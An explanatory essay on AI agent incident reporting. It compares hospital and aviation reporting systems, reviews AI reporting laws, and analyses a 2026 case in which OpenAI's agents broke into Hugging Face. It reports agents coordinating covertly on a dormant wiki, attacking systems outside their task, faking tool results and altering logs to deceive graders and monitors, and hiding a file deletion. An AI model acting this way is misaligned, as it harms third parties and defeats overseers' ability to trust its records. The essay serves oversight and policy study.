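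Outsiders who suffer the damage are often the first to know about it, but they may not know whose agent caused it. They may also miss it because they never look. The Philadelphia police had the false tip on file from the start, but it was mixed in with spam. OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026), although the dates Cable and colleagues give cover only about one month. Hardly anyone is around to notice or complain on a dormant website. Developers could make complaints easier by including the operator's name and a contact address in each agent's web requests, at least when the agent works on other people's sites.

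An account from the affected organization also helps. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in October 2026 that involved another organization, Trajectory Labs. During a third-party alignment evaluation (a test of whether models behave as intended), agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not get any private data. A website's owner can list the requests that reached it, but only the people running the agents can see what instructions the agents had. Someone reading an evaluation log might think a message in an employee's name was part of the test scenario, while the employee would know at once that it was fake.

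Comparing two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents in its logs, outside researchers find 15 in public records, and 10 are on both lists. The developer caught 10 of the researchers' 15, or two-thirds. If that rate holds generally, there were about 60 incidents in all. The two lists contain 45 different incidents, so about 15 are still missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the searches are independent, which is doubtful here because conspicuous incidents are easier for everyone to find. In that case, the true number missing would be higher. A developer can make this estimate only if both sides record dates and targets precisely enough to match their cases.

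### Agents as reporters

An agent is present at its own incidents, so in principle it could report them immediately, but the lack of a report is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file finished without reporting it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, had 44 entries by June 2026. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and took steps to hide something. METR collected striking cases, so this isn't a rate for agents in general, but those are the cases a deployer would most want reported.

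In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to mislead the automated graders by erasing or altering their own output and message logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors and graders read. This is a good reason to store an agent's log where the agent can't edit it, and to check any self-report against that copy.

The same incident gives some grounds for hope, because several agents that found the message board judged that the others were doing something unethical and refused to join. Others objected to particular plans, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent alerting staff. The agents may have had no way to do so, which a deployer can easily fix by giving each agent a tool that sends a message to a person.

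Agents could also report on each other, but working in a group seems to make them less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore or deflect problems. Much of the gap in safety came from diffusion of responsibility, with each agent leaving problems for another to handle. Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification helped reliably, but group chats and mutual criticism did not.

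The arithmetic of diffusion is unpleasant. Suppose that an agent working alone would report a given problem 30% of the time. If ten agents saw the problem and each kept to that rate independently, there would be a 97% chance of at least one report. If being in a team cut each agent's rate to 2%, the chance would fall to 18%. A single safety lead that reported 60% of the problems it saw would then do much better than the ten together. (These rates are invented. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots, so even the 97% is too optimistic.)

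A safety lead should probably stay outside the group's conversation. One agent at OpenAI hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed to be outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and went ahead. A reviewer that sees only the proposed action is harder to persuade. OpenAI already offers customers a similar reviewer, a separate model that examines an agent's riskier actions before they happen. When the company ran it on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The test was done after the fact and covered only one incident, but the result is more encouraging than anything OpenAI has published about agents volunteering reports.

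### What wider monitoring costs

Most of the work in monitoring comes from false alarms. Suppose a company has a million agent runs a month, 100 of which contain a real incident. A monitor catches 90 of those but also flags 1% of the harmless runs, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers go through about 111 false alarms for each real one. At ten minutes an alarm, this takes about 1,680 hours a month, the work of ten or eleven full-time staff. Reviewers who are nearly always right to dismiss an alarm will also soon start dismissing all of them quickly. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless runs, about one alarm in twelve would be real and the reviews would take about 180 hours a month.

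Strict rules for pausing work make false alarms even more disruptive. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is sensible for a few severe alerts, but at 10,000 alerts a month it would halt research many times a day.

Reading whole logs after an incident is slower. METR (2026) estimates that its outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of AI model time, which OpenAI provided free, and the investigators also spent six days on site. If all of that model time went on reading the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, each one cost about $300 to read. At that rate, reading 30,000 episodes would cost $9 million, though most episodes are surely shorter and would cost less.

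AI models can do much of the reading, but somebody has to check their work. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the AI analysts in that investigation repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. Those analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models may well do better.

Reviewers can save time by starting with the runs where trouble is most likely. OpenAI's figures strongly support this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. The first note on the package server also came from an agent with an impossible task, and the agents that attacked the Australian site had failed to get their data in the usual way. So a company with little time for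 review should start with runs in which the agent was stuck, especially long ones. This would miss some incidents, because nothing was blocking the model that sent the false police tip. Reading a small random sample of ordinary runs would give reviewers some chance of finding cases like that.

Privacy also limits monitoring. A reviewer may have to read a customer's mail to see what an agent did with the mailbox, and each additional log store can leak. Deployers can reduce the exposure by having software scan everything and letting people see only the flagged passages. They can also watch actions more closely than content, since an alert that an agent has used a password nobody gave it, or contacted a website outside its task, doesn't require anyone to read a message. If a customer has an agreement that the developer stores nothing, the developer has no old logs to search and can only check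 the agent while it is running.

This burden falls hardest on ordinary deployers. Risky Business, a security news outlet, asks whether a typical customer would notice a rented model leaving its network, given that leading developers and AISI took days to notice. Customers do normally run models with safeguards that these tests left out. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But a deployer that has a hundredth as many incidents per run and notices almost none of them will have a nearly empty lessons database, and its managers may conclude that they have nothing to learn.

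## Why people and companies do not report

Other people can learn from an incident only if the person who notices it reports it. Hospitals have the best measurements of how often people don't, because auditors can check staff reports against patients' medical records.

### Harm that hospitals did not record

The inspector general of the US health department compared patient records with hospitals' incident reports in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers had identified events in which medical care did harm, using the records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. The auditors then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their incident reporting systems. Every hospital had a system, but together the systems held only about 14% of the events.

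Hospital administrators told the auditors that staff had not seen 61% of the events as something to report. A nurse who thinks of an infection as an ordinary complication, for example, has no reason to report it and isn't hiding it. Another 25% of the events were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Fear of punishment, the usual explanation, surely accounts for some of the missing reports.

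Few of the reports led to a policy change either. Staff had reported 40 of the harmful events in the sample. Hospitals investigated 28 of those and changed a policy after five, or roughly 2% of all the harmful events in the sample.

The follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), looked at patients who left hospital in October 2018. The share of events missed fell from 86% in the first study to half, but the improvement is probably smaller than it looks because the second study considered more than staff incident reports. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured and made improvements after even fewer.

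A company that runs AI agents can easily go wrong in the same way. An engineer sees that an agent has found its own route to a blocked file, calls it a bug, and fixes it without reporting it. A promise of no blame won't help, because the engineer isn't afraid to report it. A short list of examples of what to report might help, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it or editing its own log.

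### Why a rising count can be good news

Differences in reporting also distort comparisons. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Detected error rates varied about tenfold between units and were higher where nurses rated their managers and colleagues highly. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors.

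Edmondson concluded that the better units were probably more willing to talk about errors. A second researcher, who did not know the units' error counts, observed them and interviewed their staff. Nurses in the units with high counts were much more open about mistakes, while those in the units with low counts feared trouble if they spoke up. The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew the true error rates, so it can't show how much of the difference in counts came from openness.

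Differences in reporting rates can reverse a ranking of units by error count. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10%. The first unit reports 16 errors and the second reports four, so a hospital that rewards low counts will reward the second unit, even though it makes twice as many errors.

Ranking AI developers by how many incidents they disclose would be just as misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many in 2026, but a developer that disclosed none may not have searched its logs. Within one company, checking a random sample of agent logs each month would help explain changes in the number of staff reports. If the incident rate in the sample stays flat while staff reports increase, people are getting better at reporting.

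### How a pilot's report works

Aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment more directly than most industries. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a near miss that pilots at another airline never heard about. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

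The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to send confessions to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. The FAA still pays for most of it. A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes something unsafe on a form. A detachable strip carries the person's name and contact details.
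2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the reporter for details.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, which leaves the reporter with the only proof of having reported.
4. The analysts delete names and remove or blur other details that could identify someone, such as the airline and the exact date.
5. The report goes into a database that anyone can search.
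6. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. A monthly newsletter, *Callback*, also sends pilots excerpts from reports on a theme.

FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license as long as the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no other violation on record in the past five years. These protections do not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

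When a controller notices that a pilot has drifted off the assigned altitude, the pilot can normally keep their license by reporting it to NASA within a week, whatever the controller does. This gives pilots a personal reason to report, and NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

Health care built its reporting systems partly on this model. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both fields, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care copied the wrong part. Hospitals and health agencies collected huge numbers of reports and treated the total as a sign of success. In aviation, he points out, a report is mainly a prompt for somebody to investigate a risk, bring together the people who can reduce it and check that they do. The five policy changes in the 2012 hospital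 study fit this criticism.

NASA's system doesn't investigate much either, but it can rely on airlines, manufacturers and accident investigators to do so. An AI reporting scheme that copied only the form and the database would leave out the investigations, which take more work.

### When a record becomes evidence

Companies also have to worry about lawsuits. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that this largely explains why they have not shared their incident data. He had expected companies and governments to build linked collections of their own, but after eight years few had done so.

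Someone who sues for damages has to show harm, and an incident record is an account of harm, usually with dates and causes. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a thorough record written to help engineers may also help the people suing the company. This legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while the parties to about 2,000 other cases waited for the result. McGregor notes that many companies still collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the word "harm".

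McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have run catalogues of software vulnerabilities for decades and companies object to those less.

Companies have reason to fear that their incident reports will be used as evidence against them. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank had argued that the report was protected legal work. But relying on lawyers can limit what a company learns from a breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with such breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations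 or to write no report at all, and limited who inside the company could see the findings.

McGregor's version is better than that because the engineers at least get a requirement. But people tend to misapply or quietly drop a requirement like "use read-only accounts" without being told what incident led to it, and other companies never see the requirement.

The advice to governments has a different gap, because a scheme for security incidents would cover prompt injection and stolen models, but many agent incidents have no attacker. The 20 incomplete visa applications from Anthropic's tests are one example. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form and found the real one when the copy failed to load. Nobody had hacked anything, so a security catalogue might well have excluded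 the case.

There is also a good case for letting courts see the evidence. If an agent destroys a small firm's records, the developer or deployer may hold the only log of what happened, and the firm would struggle to prove its case without it. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to prevent harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

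Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, looked at health care, transport and cybersecurity and found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. They recommend compulsory reporting for some incidents, voluntary reporting for the rest, and a channel for reports from the public.

Developers still disclose some incidents despite the fear of lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts after the March verdict, though OpenAI did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued the company in November, saying that its lack of safeguards led to the hack. By then, OpenAI had admitted in writing that early signals "should have" triggered a faster response, which other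 companies' lawyers have probably noticed.

### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act has a broad reporting duty that has had little practical effect so far. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must report serious incidents within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues note that the limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the only systems this reporting duty covers, to December 2027 or August 2028. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which already applies.

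California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets reporting deadlines for frontier developers, the companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. O'Melveny, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty for large developers at $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

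California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This should make companies more candid, but it also keeps the details from other developers. The state is due to publish anonymized, aggregated summaries every year starting in 2027. A developer might learn from such a summary that three incidents happened, but not what to change.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version covered only disasters on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

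Federal duties are vaguer. Hoefer writes that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a defense official, in charge of designing the process. A day later NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices, which include notifying the government, warning affected parties and setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company. All of this is voluntary. In November NIST still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

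One of the competing bills in Congress, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST support voluntary reporting of AI flaws and create a national database of them. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviors that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. That would cover most near misses. For incidents, the bill would only require NIST to convene people to consider a voluntary process and to report back to Congress within three years. The bill contains no safe harbor.

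A rival bill would require AI firms to report serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Neither approach looked close to becoming law in the fall. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

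Leading developers also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects: weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that breaks its operator's limits doesn't fit neatly under any of these, though a flaw it exposed might. The forum has no part in compulsory reporting, and it warns against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how members use the arrangement were unclear, so outsiders can't judge whether it works.

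### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face break-in

California's reporting law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, although most people would expect such a law to apply when an AI system hacks another company. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

SB 53's definition makes this understandable. Nobody was killed or injured, so the clause on loss of control doesn't apply. The clause on deception seems closer to applying, since some agents tried to alter their own logs. But it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law limits to dangers such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Someone could argue that agents with these hacking skills raised that risk, but a company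 deciding whether to report itself is unlikely to make that argument.

| Rule or channel | Standing in December 2026 | Would it have captured the break-in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Probably not, since the agents were in internal tests |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | In force | OpenAI did notify EU authorities |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to state officials |
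| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Probably not, since it uses California's definition |
| Federal practices | Voluntary, published three months after the break-in | Yes, as a control incident |
| H.R. 9333 | Bill | Yes, as a flaw, if OpenAI chose to report it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary, members only | Possibly in part |

The EU result comes from *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. The brief adds that EU rules don't require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. A notification can therefore satisfy the law without preventing the same mistake at another company.

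California officials defended the threshold, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable argument for not reporting a stolen laptop, but a swarm of agents attacking another company is a very different incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

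OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but a company that volunteers information can also limit what it discloses. Other companies would most want to know how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how it handled the warnings, but Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed not to examine either.

### Reporting near misses

GovAI recommends that compulsory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes trials of safe harbors for candid early reports. The rest of its seven recommendations concern independent investigation, tracing agents to their operators, keeping data, and making sure that developers carry out fixes and share lessons.

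The dates of the Hugging Face incident support the first two changes. OpenAI's staff saw agents using forbidden internet access around May 26. A 15-day deadline starting then would have required a report by June 10, a month before the break-in. If the 15 days had started only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, on July 20, the report could have arrived as late as August 4, well after Hugging Face had told the public. Only the earlier kind of report could have prevented the incident, and only if OpenAI's staff had recognized what they saw and someone at the state had read the report and called back.

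Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The problem is volume, because agents try blocked actions constantly. Suppose a developer has a million agent runs a month and 0.1% of them contain a near miss. At four hours each, the 1,000 reports would take 4,000 hours a month, the work of about 25 people, and the state would then have to read them.

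A workable rule would require full reports only when an agent got past a control, whether or not it did harm. Monthly counts by type would be enough for attempts that the controls stopped. The Frontier Model Forum fairly complains that short deadlines leave no time for proper analysis. Regulators can address this by asking for a few lines at first and the full account later.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

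Safe harbor is harder to get right. The older proposal *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It would also have them pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

A rough calculation shows why fines may not be enough. Suppose that a candid report raises a company's chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit from 10% to 20%. Reporting then costs $2 million on average. If the state would discover a missing report 30% of the time and impose SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, silence costs $300,000. On money alone, the company keeps quiet. If a safe harbor kept the report out of court and cut the added risk to one percentage point, reporting would cost $200,000 and become the cheaper choice. (All of these figures except the maximum fine are invented.)

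The law can protect incident reports without harming victims, provided that it leaves the underlying evidence available to them. American law already does this in other fields. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in a suit for damages over a plane crash, but they can use factual evidence from the wreckage and from witnesses. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to keep certain safety analyses out of most lawsuits, while patients keep their right to their medical records. For an agent incident, a similar law would protect the developer's explanation of what it did wrong, but a victim's lawyer could still demand the agent logs.

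The hospital law had already been in force for 13 years when hospitals missed half of the harm in the inspector general's second study. Legal protection doesn't help when staff don't see an event as reportable, so a safe harbor also needs a clear list of what to report.

Aviation's exceptions would be worth copying too. A company that hid an incident, or reported it only after a journalist called, should get no protection. A ten-day limit that ran from the first clear warning would have given OpenAI a strong reason to report in early June. A pilot also loses protection for breaking a rule deliberately, but that exception is harder to apply to a company whose agents act on their own and whose staff decide to let them continue. A safe harbor should probably cover the first warning but not the decision to ignore it.

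The anonymity of the pilots' reporting system will not transfer to the largest AI developers. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about a swarm of agents that attacked a major AI platform would immediately reveal which company wrote it. Anonymity could work for individual employees, or for the much larger number of companies that only use agents.

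### The companies that no rule covers

Most of those companies have no duty to report. Laws like New York's decide who must report partly by how much computing power a company used to train its model. Responding to the New York law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should include those companies too. In their view, an agent's independence, its tools and the setting it works in are better indicators of danger than computing power.

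Matias and Zhang also point out that developers often can't see what goes wrong. When a company runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines, the developer gets no logs. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. No frontier developer would have been able to report an outbreak. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone from the model's developer to the company that deploys the agent.

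They are right about this. For example, no rule in the table would have required a report from the retailer whose agent paid refunds five times, yet other retailers could use the lesson now. But they generalize too much when they say that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their logs, but others refused to take part in the attack, so the problem varies with the agent and the situation.

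But extending California's duty to every deployer would probably fail. A clinic with one booking agent has no lawyer to work out whether an event qualifies, and the state could not read all the reports. Matias and Zhang themselves want infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A voluntary scheme modeled on the one for pilots would suit small deployers much better than a legal threshold. It would involve a short form, a phone call from someone who understands agents, a report with the names removed, and a newsletter in return.

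*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats whether a regulator or another body runs the system as a basic design decision. H.R. 9333 would allow a university or research institution to run its database. Like NASA, neither could fine anyone. But the bill doesn't protect people who report or require anyone to send them anything back, while pilots who report to NASA get both.

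## How to tell whether a lesson is true

A report in a database can be wrong. In the refund story, the retailer's engineer wrote that the agent had repeated refunds after timeouts and that the team had switched off automatic retries. Anyone relying on that note needs to check whether customers received the same refund more than once, whether the timeouts caused the repeats, and whether switching off retries will prevent them. Bank statements can confirm the overpayments but not their cause. If the agent paid twice because impatient customers had written in twice, switching off retries won't prevent more duplicate refunds.

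### Did it happen?

The Agent Incident Registry has strict rules for deciding whether an event took place. Its staff must fetch at least one source and copy from it, word for word, a sentence that confirms the report. They quarantine leads they can't verify and don't count them. The registry marks a record as medium confidence if the only evidence is second-hand. Software then classifies each record, and a curator reviews the result, giving a written reason for any change. Curators also look for duplicates, such as two records that rest on the same quote, because ten news stories based on one company's blog post are still one source.

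The registry classifies an incident as realized harm only if somebody was actually harmed. If a researcher shows that an agent on a live system could leak customer data, but nobody suffers from it, the registry classifies it as a demonstration. Without this rule, an increase in research would look like an increase in harm to customers.

Enkrypt AI, the security company behind the registry, stands to gain if agents look dangerous. It also sorts the records by its own list of risks. Readers can check any record against its source, but they can't easily see which leads the company chose not to follow. The company does warn that its counts depend on who publishes rather than on who gets attacked.

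A bigger limitation is that verifying a source doesn't show that the cause it gives is correct. If a developer publishes a mistaken explanation of an incident, a record that quotes it accurately will still pass every check.

### The pull of an obvious cause

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects nearly every incident review because the reviewers know the outcome. The network scan at OpenAI on June 27 looks more alarming now than it did to the people on call. OpenAI uses the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight" about its missed warnings. That is reasonable, but it is also convenient, because its responders already knew about the agents' messages.

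A company can test such a judgment by asking experienced responders to review the alert without knowing the outcome. It could mix the June alert with 50 others from the same period, disguise the details, and ask the responders which runs they would pause. If most of them pause the June run but few of the other runs, the original decision was probably a mistake. If they also pause 30 harmless runs, following the lesson "stop whenever agents scan the network" would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

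*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much it helps to know that something went wrong. It used failed runs by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. Another AI model could change one action in each run, and the original agent then continued from there. GPT-6.1 Sol's changes raised the success rate by 45 points when it read the whole record and knew that the run had failed, and by 31 points when it watched the same runs unfold without knowing how they would end. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

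Reviewers also tend to look for a single root cause. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Its technical report describes other conditions too, including flaws in the package server, a login that many agents shared, and training that had rewarded models for going outside their tasks. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the break-in might not have happened. If a form has room for only one root cause, a security engineer will probably write "flaw in the package server" and a test designer "impossible tasks". It is better to list all the conditions, ask whether the event would have happened without each one, and choose the easiest to remove.

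The best place to intervene may not be where the trouble began. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, the agent handled a complaint about late deliveries and sent the customer an inadequate e-mail at step 43 of 44. Nine of the 13 models they tested rewrote the e-mail, and the run then succeeded in at least four out of five attempts. Two models instead made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which worked three times out of five. A third approach was to change the amount of a refund at step 42. The diagnosis looked plausible, but the change made things worse. The run failed in all five attempts, compared with three successes out of five when the agent repeated its own refund.

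### Two accounts of the same break-in

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's explanation of an incident. The Hugging Face break-in is an exception, because OpenAI's own investigation and an outside one came out on the same day in August. The outside investigation was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

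| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records, with help from outside security experts | Three visits to OpenAI, about 1,300 agent transcripts, a copy of the main message board, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Period | May to late July | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the data from July 7 onward |
| Method | Security forensics, and searches through the reasoning text and outputs of millions of runs | AI models searched the transcripts for particular behaviors, and people checked some of the results |
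| Why agents attacked | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked |
| Tampering with records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors read | At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool results |
| Stated limits | Still reviewing how it handled earlier signs | Missing activity, unreliable AI analysts, and no examination of training, safeguards or OpenAI's response |

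The accounts differ most on motive. According to METR's reconstruction, the agents worked out within hours how to generate the answer to any task. They then went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, which they thought might read their transcripts and fail them for not hacking the target in the intended way. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, therefore calls the attack a cover-up. The attack was also unnecessary, because OpenAI was not running any such check and an agent could have received full marks by submitting its generated answer.

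The lesson depends on why the agents broke in. If they were after solutions, the lesson is to keep solutions where agents can't reach them. On METR's account, that would have done little, because the agents could already produce the answers. Telling them how the scorer worked might have prevented the break-in, but many of them would then have cheated without being noticed, and OpenAI would have recorded their high scores as genuine.

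The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. METR had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The analysts found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, but that 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' records. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for 30%. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. METR's account is probably closer to the truth, but the evidence supports only the rough conclusion that the agents were mostly interested in the scorer and often wanted solutions too.

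The statements about tampering are harder to reconcile. In one transcript that METR describes, an agent intercepted a command that should have printed "REAL" and substituted its own output, so the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". Both accounts could still be right if the log accurately recorded a false result. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Investigators should therefore check an agent's log against records from systems the agent could not control, such as a website it contacted.

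ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which would be at least 269 of the 898 tasks. But OpenAI counts only 198 tasks that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have received credit for about 70 tasks that they cannot have solved as intended.

### What the outsiders added

METR's most useful contribution may have been checking whether it had all the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

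OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. It needed this larger set to discover that agents had successfully faked tool results. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its report would have missed one of its main findings.

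Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the agents received. METR does not print the prompt either, but it found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. So the lesson "tell agents which methods they may use" would not have been new to OpenAI.

METR was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates, added one of the seven questions and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR took no payment, and said that the cuts it did not flag were unimportant to its conclusions. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and said this affected some of its editing decisions. Air accident investigators don't depend on invitations, because they can demand records by law. Training was outside METR's remit, so OpenAI is the only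 source for the explanation that it had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior.

Another problem with METR's unreliable AI analysts was that their model had taken part in the attack. One analyst reviewed an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, and failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

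Much of METR's evidence about motives comes from the agents' reasoning text. The model wrote this text during the event, so it is better evidence than a person's memory of their reasons a month later. The agents also wrote frankly about how to deceive the scorer. But the text doesn't prove why an agent acted, because a model can act under an influence that never appears in its reasoning, or write a good reason for something it would have done anyway.

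Relying on an agent's reasoning could even lead a reader to the wrong remedy. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and then attacks on other servers continued. Better instructions might still help, though a reader could conclude from this case that they are useless. OpenAI later found far fewer attacks on infrastructure in tests that used the instructions and software from its products. Those tests changed the instructions and the software together, so they don't show which one helped. Finding out would require changing one at a time and watching what the agents do.

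### Replaying the event

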